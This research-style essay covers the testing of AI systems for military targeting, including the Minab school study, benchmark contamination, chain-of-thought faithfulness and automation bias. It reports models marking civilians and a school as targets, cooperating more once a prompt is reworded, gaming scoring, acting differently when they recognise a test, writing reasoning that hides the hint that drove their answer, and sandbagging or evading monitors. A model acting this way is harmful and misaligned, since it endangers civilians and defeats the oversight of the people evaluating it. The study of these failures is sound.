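### Fourteen models and a school in Minab

Armed forces have begun to use language models for the separate task of choosing targets. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) notes that the US Department of Defense has used machine vision in targeting since 2021, and argues that language models have since come into use much faster than anyone could test them for real conditions.

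The company Vals AI tested what such models select in three settings, described in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026). In one, models marked targets in drone pictures, mostly computer-generated, of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The battlefield contained soldiers and armoured vehicles, but also civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. In another, models reported whether people were visible at a series of locations, and then saw pictures of the strikes that followed. The third used real satellite images of Minab, in Iran, where a school hit by a US strike in February 2026 stands next to a military complex. The study covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

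In the drone pictures, models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. The survey with strikes measured willingness more than recognition. GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in the seventh round and Claude Opus 5.5 in the eighteenth, while five other models continued to the end, according to *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an article from the Albanian news site Albeu.

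The satellite test has the clearest ground truth. Vals AI used images from 2024 and 2025, when a wall already separated the school from the base. The wall has been there since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026). Vals AI asked each model to identify military targets by giving coordinates or drawing boxes. A trial counted against the model if a point fell inside the school's outline or a box covered the building, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Under this rule, a loose box round the whole complex could count the same as a point on the school's roof.

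The researchers gave each model 32 ordinary trials and 32 with a reworded task. The rewording made refusals much less common. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* gives counts for Claude Opus 5.5 and the OpenAI models, and the other counts below are calculated from percentages in Albeu.

| Model | Developer | Marked the school, ordinary trials | Marked the school, reworded trials |
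|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 13 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 11 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 10 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 0 of 32 | 13 of 32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 0 of 32 | 9 of 32 |

The OpenAI models' zeros probably mean that they declined to pick targets, not that they recognised the school. According to Albeu, GPT-6 Astra selected at least one target in the drone pictures in 6 per cent of ordinary trials and 92 per cent of reworded ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 17 and 90 per cent. Once the OpenAI models were mostly cooperating, they marked the school about as often as the models from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek did. A refusal protects the school in that trial, but it is not evidence that the model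 can distinguish a school from a base.

The reworded trials are therefore the better comparison of recognition. Claude Opus 5.5 still did worst in these trials, at 72 per cent, while the other six models in the table ranged from 28 to 47 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because a model may process the picture less thoroughly when the wording changes.

The same distinction matters when comparing one developer's models over time. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, chose a target in only 6 per cent of satellite trials, so it could have marked the school in at most 6 per cent, however badly it read the picture. Albeu puts the overall rate for Opus 5.5 at 92 per cent. Vals AI links the rise to Anthropic's January 2026 revision of the written principles it trains its models on. The timing fits, but the two models differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the effect of the revision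 on its own.

If the 32 ordinary trials were independent, 22 marks would put Opus 5.5's underlying rate between about 51 and 82 per cent. That range covers only images of one school. To estimate how often a model marks schools beside military bases, testers would need many such sites, not more trials at Minab. To find out whether a model missed the wall, mistook the school for a barracks, or assumed that everything near a base belonged to it, they would also have to change one feature at a time, for example by comparing the same picture with and without the base.

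Vals AI cautions that its tests were not designed to measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether their choices comply with the laws of war, or how well they would work within US military procedures. The tests left out the legal checks and human reviewers in those procedures, and the Pentagon has versions of some models that Vals AI could not test. EconoTimes reports that general-purpose models are currently too slow for live targeting from a drone, and that the researchers worry more about people using them to label large amounts of footage for training smaller systems. If a model labelled the school as military, a smaller system trained on those labels could learn the mistake, and a test that used the same model's labels would score the mistake as correct.

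Anthropic responded that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and that it bans users who do this. It also said that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the study tests Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses and is developing more safeguards for drones and drone software. Google said its models are not designed or intended for these purposes. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to the reporters, according to NDTV.

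Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 before releasing it in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's results on standard usage-policy tests as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5, although it did worse in longer conversations about tracking and surveillance. An average across many types of request can stay level while results on one type get much worse.

### When the test itself misleads

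A test set is contaminated if the model has already seen the questions or answers in training. Language models learn from much of the public web, which includes many benchmarks. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) examined a popular benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source programs. Models received only the description of each bug, not the code, and had to name the file that contained it. The highest accuracy was 76 per cent on the benchmark and 53 per cent on programs outside it. Memorised answers are a likely cause of the gap, though some of it may arise because the benchmark's programs are better known.

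Testers can check whether a model has memorised the test data. In one of its September evaluations, Anthropic asked models to work out where 6,000 public photographs had been taken. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the best human players of a similar game. Because the photographs had been online for years, Anthropic repeated the test with pictures from after the models' training data ended, and the results were similar. In another evaluation, models estimated where people lived from a week of their posts. As a check, Anthropic gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 of these people, which would have been enough for a model that had memorised the dataset. No model did better than always guessing New York would have.

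The Minab test could have this problem too. News organisations around the world covered the strike, so training data that run past February 2026 may include reports about the school. A model trained on those reports might avoid the school because it has memorised them, and do worse at a similar place that nobody has written about.

Variation between runs can also mislead, especially when a test is small. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that when only the random seed changed, a model's scores on small mathematics benchmarks varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. This variation matters for safety testing too. In Vals AI's data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash marked the school in 10 of 32 ordinary trials. A tester who saw only three of those trials, picked at random, would have had a 31 per cent chance of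 missing this behaviour.

A model can also get a high score by exploiting a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured how often models did this across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A high score from a model near the top of that range may reflect gaps in the scoring more than the model's ability to do the task.

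The drone classifier cannot distinguish a test from a mission, but a language model sometimes can. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. In the same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced text saying it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of conversations in an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence if the model could recognise the test, and counting how often a model mentions being tested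 will miss cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it.

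## Experiments on explanations and on the people who rely on them

A faithful explanation might show that the drone classifier recognises ambulances by the hospital car park around them, even when this is not apparent from its test scores. But the explanation is of little use if the analyst who reads it accepts wrong labels as readily as before. Researchers have therefore run experiments both on explanations and on the people who make decisions with them.

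### How attribution methods work

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. For images, developers usually display these scores as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image.

The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the "ambulance" score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel. If the score were 3a + 0.1b for two pixels a and b, the gradient would be 3 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

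An important feature can have a zero gradient. Suppose the score depends on the redness r of a roof marking, equalling 2r until r reaches 0.5 and then staying at 1. At r = 0.8 the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 without the marking. Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black picture, to the real picture, and multiplies the average by the distance. Between r = 0 and r = 0.8 the average gradient is 1.25, so the marking gets a value of 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

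SHAP, published the same year, divides the score among the features using an idea from game theory. Suppose the score is 0 with neither a red cross nor a car park in the picture, 0.6 with only the cross, 0.4 with only the car park and 0.9 with both. The cross raises the score by 0.6 if it is added first and by 0.5 if it is added after the car park, so SHAP gives it the average, 0.55. The same calculation gives the car park 0.35. To "remove" a feature, the program usually replaces it with values from other pictures.

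The two numbers add up to 0.9, the whole difference between this score and the baseline score. Integrated Gradients has the same property, which researchers call completeness. Completeness makes the numbers look like a full account of the decision.

### Maps that ignore the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a simple test of faithfulness. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the saliency map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot reflect what the trained network learned.

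Guided backpropagation and a variant called Guided GradCAM failed because they produced the same map however many layers were random. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. Maps did change for the plain gradient and for GradCAM, which measures how regions of the network's last image-processing layer affect the score.

After the top layers were randomized, the positive and negative values in the Integrated Gradients map no longer matched the original map, but the outline of the bird in the picture was still visible. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. A person looking at the map could easily think it was sound.

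In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network. An analyst who sees the outline of an ambulance highlighted may conclude that the classifier recognised the vehicle, even though the map would look much the same for a classifier that had learned nothing.

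*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. If there is only one object, a faithful map and an edge detector may both outline it, so the test reveals little. A method that fails may therefore still be useful on other tasks. Passing is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

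### Why an attribution can mislead

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general limit that covers both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For example, three networks whose only feature is the marking's redness, r, can all give a score of 0 at r = 0 and 0.5 at r = 0.5. Near r = 0.5, the first network's score is rising, the second's is flat, and the third's is falling after a peak. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score minus the baseline score, so with a baseline of r = 0 the marking gets 0.5 in all three networks. This attribution does not show whether a redder marking would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

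With more features, the proof also uses linearity, which means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must get the attribution it would get by itself. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any two kinds of behaviour near an input, a flexible enough family of models, such as ordinary ReLU networks, contains two models that have the same attribution but differ in which kind of behaviour they show.

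Someone who looks only at the attribution therefore cannot be sure of doing better than guessing. Suppose an engineer has a rule that uses only the attribution to detect whether a network responds to small changes in a feature, and the rule has at least a 90 per cent chance of flagging any network that responds. Then there is some network that ignores such changes but that the rule still flags at least 90 per cent of the time.

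This is a worst case, and real training might rarely produce such networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanation methods could be used to tell if increasing an individual feature would raise the output, and if the output depended noticeably on that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The experiments tested only individual features, which in an image are single pixels, whereas a drone analyst would want to know about a whole region such as the car park. The theorem does extend to groups of features.

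Changing the feature and running the network again is more reliable. For ten pixels, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a dependence over 90 per cent of the time without false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. Developers could test the drone classifier similarly by editing the car park out of many pictures and counting how often the label changes. The edits have to look realistic, or the network may be reacting to the editing instead of the missing car park.

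*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on ranking features that occur together. When two features, such as the red cross and the car park, nearly always appear in the same pictures, equally accurate networks can rely on different ones. An explanation method must then change its ranking between these networks, be wrong about one of them, or leave the two features unranked. The core proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it.

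This matters to a reviewer who approved the classifier because it relied on the cross, since the same ranking then has to hold after retraining. It matters less to an engineer who is debugging one network and doesn't need the ranking to hold for another.

### Does written reasoning mention the real reason?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an explanation, and engineers often treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

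Nobody has a complete record of why a model gave an answer, so researchers supply a reason themselves and check whether the model's explanation includes it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) applied this method to models trained to reason at length. When the professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence in its reasoning 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary model built on the same base. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell to 25 per cent when the hint was a black square marking the suggested option, and every model's rate was close to zero when the user replied that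 the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure.

Chua and Evans also looked for a cause. Developers often train ordinary models with a second model that scores their whole response, including the reasoning. GPT-4o stood in for this scoring model and usually gave higher scores to responses that left the hint out. The evidence is indirect because the companies' own scoring models were not available, but it suggests that rewarding convincing explanations can make them less faithful.

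Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported lower rates in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 39 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found rates from 40 to 90 per cent, with DeepSeek-R1 at 75 per cent. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which may explain part of the difference for DeepSeek-R1.

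The judging method also matters. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the written reasoning presented each answer as depending on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words, then sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint that changed the answer | Mentioned, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentioned, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
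| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The word search counts a text that mentions the professor in passing and then gives a different reason for the answer, but a judge looking for dependence does not. Young did not have people label a sample to find out which method was more accurate. It would therefore be a mistake to treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model, like the failure rate of a part.

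A user may not see the model's reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If a targeting system displayed only a model's conclusion and a short justification, its operator could miss a reason given in the longer text.

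### Written reasoning as a warning

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint experiments demand too much, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every written account leaves something out, and an incomplete account is not necessarily false. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", but it would not reassure an analyst if the omitted item changed the answer.

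The case for relying on a model's written reasoning is stronger when the aim is only to catch dangerous behaviour. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, considers whether reasoning that leaves some things out still contains enough information for monitoring. METR distinguished clues that a model can use at once, such as "The answer is D", from clues that it has to work through, such as a calculation whose result identifies the answer. To use the second kind, the model may have to write the steps down. METR found that when models needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to detect that they had used it.

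This makes written reasoning more useful for detecting a complicated plan than for detecting a quick misjudgement. A model planning a long sabotage would probably have to write much of the plan down. But a model might mistake a school for a barracks directly from the picture, then write a plausible account of military vehicles in the yard, in which the monitor would find nothing suspicious.

The defence also depends on models needing to write things down, and this may change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and sometimes evaded the monitors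 during sabotage tasks. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, calls the drop in monitorability "substantial".

These results mostly come from tests in which people instructed the model to hide. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better behaviour, which may be right, but the lower count is harder to interpret if the monitors read the model's reasoning and that reasoning has become less informative. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and says developers need ways of checking models other than reading their reasoning.

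Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes data through some of the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. More of the work can therefore happen without words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning.

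### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity directly. The easiest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from the network's intermediate numbers. If a probe can detect from those numbers whether a picture contains a hospital, then the network has information about hospitals, but it may not use that information to label ambulances. To establish that it does, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes.

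In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested an explanation of a language model's answer by changing the model's internal activity. They asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found activity corresponding to Texas. When they replaced it with activity corresponding to California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is much better evidence of a cause than a heat map, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and predicted the effect.

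The same study found that the model gave an unfaithful explanation of its own arithmetic. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

Studying internal activity can also help investigators find something they weren't told about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective without disclosing it, then gave the model to four teams. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only converse with the model did not. The result is not a pure test of interpretability, because some of the successful teams' evidence came from the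 training data. Those teams also knew there was something to find.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their method simplifies the network before tracing it. Findings like these can show that a particular mechanism exists and affects a particular output, but not yet that a large model contains no other mechanism that would produce a dangerous output under different conditions. For the drone classifier, an engineer might confirm that internal activity related to car parks affects the ambulance label and retrain the network to correct it, but would still not have a list of everything else the label depends on.

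### Do explanations improve decisions?

If an explanation is reasonably faithful, the next thing to measure is whether an analyst who has it accepts more correct labels and rejects more wrong ones.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with an AI system. They recruited about 1,600 people online. Some judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Everyone saw the system's recommendation, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that had influenced it most. The researchers chose systems about as accurate as the participants, so that people and systems could in principle correct each other's mistakes. The recommendations helped, but the explanations added no clear benefit. The explanations made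 people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Clinicians had a similar problem in a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. The researchers asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heat map.

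Other cases used a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps for these models highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, so an attentive reader could have noticed the fault. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is the closest of these experiments to the drone analyst's situation, because the explanation pointed to the wrong part of the picture and most of the loss of accuracy remained.

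Making a model more transparent can make its errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people predict the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's full formula and others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the formula were worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake on an unusual flat, perhaps because they had too much information to look at.

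Reviews that combine many experiments have reached similar conclusions. Max Schemmer and colleagues found in a 2022 meta-analysis that people did better with explained AI advice than with no advice, but no better than with unexplained advice. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, expressing differences in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring systems could be compared.

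People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together gave a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. Explanations made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence about current language models, which can answer follow-up questions about their advice.

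Explanations sometimes help people reject wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze. A highlighted route reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard, because following the route was much less work than solving the maze. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to check it.

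A heat map over a truck is harder to check than a highlighted route. It shows the analyst which pixels mattered, but the analyst still has to decide whether they show a truck. An explanation such as "this vehicle matches the one photographed here yesterday" would be easier to check if the system supplied yesterday's photograph.

### Automation bias

Even without an explanation, people tend to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured this automation bias with students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had an automatic aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. The aid also gave some wrong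 instructions, and students often followed them although the instruments contradicted them.

Experience gives only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists examined breast X-rays and assigned them to standard risk categories after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group chose the right category 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

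In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied automation bias in a national security setting. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. Participants gave a first answer, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser sounded and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

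In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also mattered. The finding about knowledge is a reason to doubt that a short introductory course would protect operators, and such a course might even give them the wrong amount of confidence. But Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge and did not assign it at random, so people who know a lot about AI may also differ from the others in other ways. Only an experiment that trained some participants and not others could show the effect of training.

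The sample was large but came from the general public. Unlike the participants, soldiers have practised identifying aircraft, work under orders, and have colleagues who may question a decision or press for one. An online participant also loses nothing by picking the wrong aircraft, whereas a crew that waits too long may die. It is unclear whether these higher stakes would make soldiers accept warnings more or less often than the participants did, because fear of an attack encourages people to accept a warning, while fear of killing civilians encourages them to check it.

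Most of the experiments on explanations also let people take as long as they liked. Under time pressure, an operator may not read an explanation at all, and journalists have described operators in recent wars approving targets very quickly. Experimenters usually include many wrong recommendations so that they have enough to study. If a fielded system is wrong once in 200 cases, an operator can go for days without seeing an error and gradually stop looking for one. The experiments could therefore underestimate how often operators accept wrong recommendations in real operations, though professional training and a second reviewer would reduce how often this happens.

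### The dispute over military explainability

Advocates of explainable military systems often base their case on the law. Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. These advocates argue that a commander who sees only "military truck, 94 per cent" cannot tell what the label is based on, and so cannot weigh it against other intelligence or decide whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

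Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives more practical reasons for wanting explanations. Operators who do not understand a system's decisions may distrust it and hesitate, which loses the benefit of its speed. Developers who do not know why a system failed cannot prevent the same failure. In the article's hypothetical example, a system confuses two buildings and picks the wrong one for an airstrike, but that building also happens to contain enemy fighters. Everyone counts the strike as a success, so nobody corrects the fault.

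Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations are mainly useful to the people who design systems and investigate their failures. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. For instance, operators of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, need to know when it will work, not how to explain each choice. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. An advance list of everything that might affect its decisions would be either incomplete or too long to use.

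Wood sees a different difficulty when a person does supervise the system. A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the mistake, and a long one takes time that the operator does not have. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a network's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on the same picture of a dog. Commanders might also treat explanations as a formality and assign operators who hardly know the system.

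Wood would rather have a "handler" who trains with one system for a long time, as a soldier does with a combat dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind but learns when it is likely to misbehave. Wood cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, to show that understanding the mechanism is not enough. The ship's combat system could in principle be understood, and Wood blames the shootdown on the crew's overconfidence in the system and the poor design of its displays.

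The experiments mostly support Wood's view of operators. Jabbour's clinicians still followed the biased models when heat maps pointed to the wrong places. Bansal's participants accepted more advice when they were given explanations, whether the advice was right or wrong. These results also weaken the Brookings argument about trust, because an explanation that makes operators act faster is harmful when the label is wrong.

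Wood is too confident about the benefits for engineers, though. Debugging typically involves looking for features that the network should not be using, and this is one of the tasks on which SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Engineers get better evidence by changing the input or the network's internal activity and running the network again. In the Brookings example, they would need to know which building was the intended one before they could even suspect a fault.

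The legal argument is right that a commander needs reasons, but the Protocol requires reasons about the target, and a saliency map describes the network. A perfectly faithful map might show that the network relied on a truck's canvas cover, but the commander would still not know whether soldiers or farmers owned the truck. At Minab, an up-to-date register of schools would have been more useful for verifying the target than knowing which pixels led a model to mark the building. The Red Cross wording also concerns a weapon's effects, which a commander may be able to predict from thorough testing without any explanation of single decisions. An explanation can help with the legal duty when it points the commander to evidence that someone can check quickly and independently.

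Wood's proposal for handlers has been tested less than explanations have. Dratsch's radiologists had long experience of X-rays but none of that particular AI system, so their mistakes don't refute the proposal. In a 2019 experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that an update could make an AI system more accurate and still make the team of person and system perform worse, because it introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust the system. Developers can retrain a classifier overnight, much faster than a dog's habits change, and they might do so often during a war because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. After each update, the handler would need time to learn the new version's faults, or at least a list of the cases in which its labels differ from the old one's.

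Both sides accept that investigators need to find out what went wrong after a mistaken strike. A stored heat map or written reasoning is poor evidence, since either may misrepresent how the network reached its label. If the armed forces keep the original sensor data and the exact version of the network, investigators can rerun the network with the canvas cover or the building next door removed from the picture and see whether the label changes.

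## Simulation, live trials and runtime safeguards

In service, the drone classifier gets its pictures from a camera on a vibrating aircraft, runs on a small chip that may overheat, and sends its labels to the analyst over a radio link that may fail. A network that scores well on stored pictures can still do badly under these conditions, so military testers work in stages, from the network alone up to a unit in the field. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) describes these stages for US test teams.

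### From the network to the field

Testers first examine the network by itself. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their labelled data for testing, and may reserve part of that for an outside test team. Testers also check what the developers trained the network to maximise. The guidebook gives the example of a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only the share of attacks detected, training will push the detector towards false alarms, perhaps so many that troops cannot use it, even though it scores well on the contract's measure.

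Next, engineers integrate the network with the rest of the system. They run the combined system first in a fully digital simulation, then in a simulation connected to some real hardware, then in a prototype, and finally in something close to the production version. These steps can reveal that the chip is too slow or that dirt on the lens causes the network to make errors. The guidebook advises adding components gradually, so that it is easier to identify which one caused a problem. If the cause is the network, developers may have to retrain it and repeat the earlier tests.

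In operational trials, people like the eventual users carry out realistic missions with the system. These trials come closest to validation because they measure whether the system helps a unit do its job. The guidebook warns against using engineers, contractors or "golden" crews to judge the quality of operators' training. A hand-picked crew might catch errors that a tired analyst would let through.

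Testing continues after the system enters service. Testers compare recent pictures with the training pictures and set thresholds in advance for when to intervene. This comparison can detect a change in the pictures without correct labels, but to measure how much accuracy has fallen, somebody has to find out what the vehicles really were. The records may also be slow to arrive. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies chapter on the Department of the Air Force (DAF), reports that commercial tools for monitoring and retraining often assume a fast, constant connection, which forward units may not have in a conflict.

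The Air Force traditionally finished developmental testing, which checks technical specifications, before it began operational testing. The National Academies conclude that this clear division does not work for AI, because developers keep retraining models as conditions change. Under the guidebook, users therefore get involved earlier and testers stay involved longer. This is expensive because a programme has to keep test teams and equipment it would normally cut back after fielding.

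### Choosing the test points

Live flights cost too much for testers to try every combination of conditions. Height (500 or 2,000 metres), light (noon or dusk), season (summer or winter) and camouflage nets (off or on) alone make 16 combinations. If testers start with a low summer flight at noon without nets, and each later flight differs from the first in only one condition, they never test nets in winter. They would miss a fault that appears only when nets and winter occur together.

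A designed experiment chooses the combinations so that the effect of each condition can be estimated separately. One standard design uses the eight combinations in which an even number of conditions take their second value. Four of these flights have nets and four do not, and each group is split equally between high and low, noon and dusk, and summer and winter flights. The difference between the groups' average scores therefore estimates the effect of nets. The same eight flights can be regrouped to estimate the effects of height, light and season.

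Halving the number of flights loses some information. If accuracy drops by more than the separate effects combined, these eight flights cannot show whether the extra loss comes from flying high at dusk or from nets in winter. Other designs only ensure that every pair of settings appears at least once. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen flights cover all the pairs.

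Designed experiments usually rely on performance changing smoothly between the tested points. Engineers know where this assumption fails for an aircraft, for example near the speed of sound, but no theory predicts where a neural network's behaviour will change abruptly. The Department of Defense warns that these designs tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is. It suggests using them to measure average performance and looking for the worst cases with adversarial searches, in which each result determines the next test. Such searches need many runs, and the available tools depend on a trustworthy simulator.

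### The gap between simulation and reality

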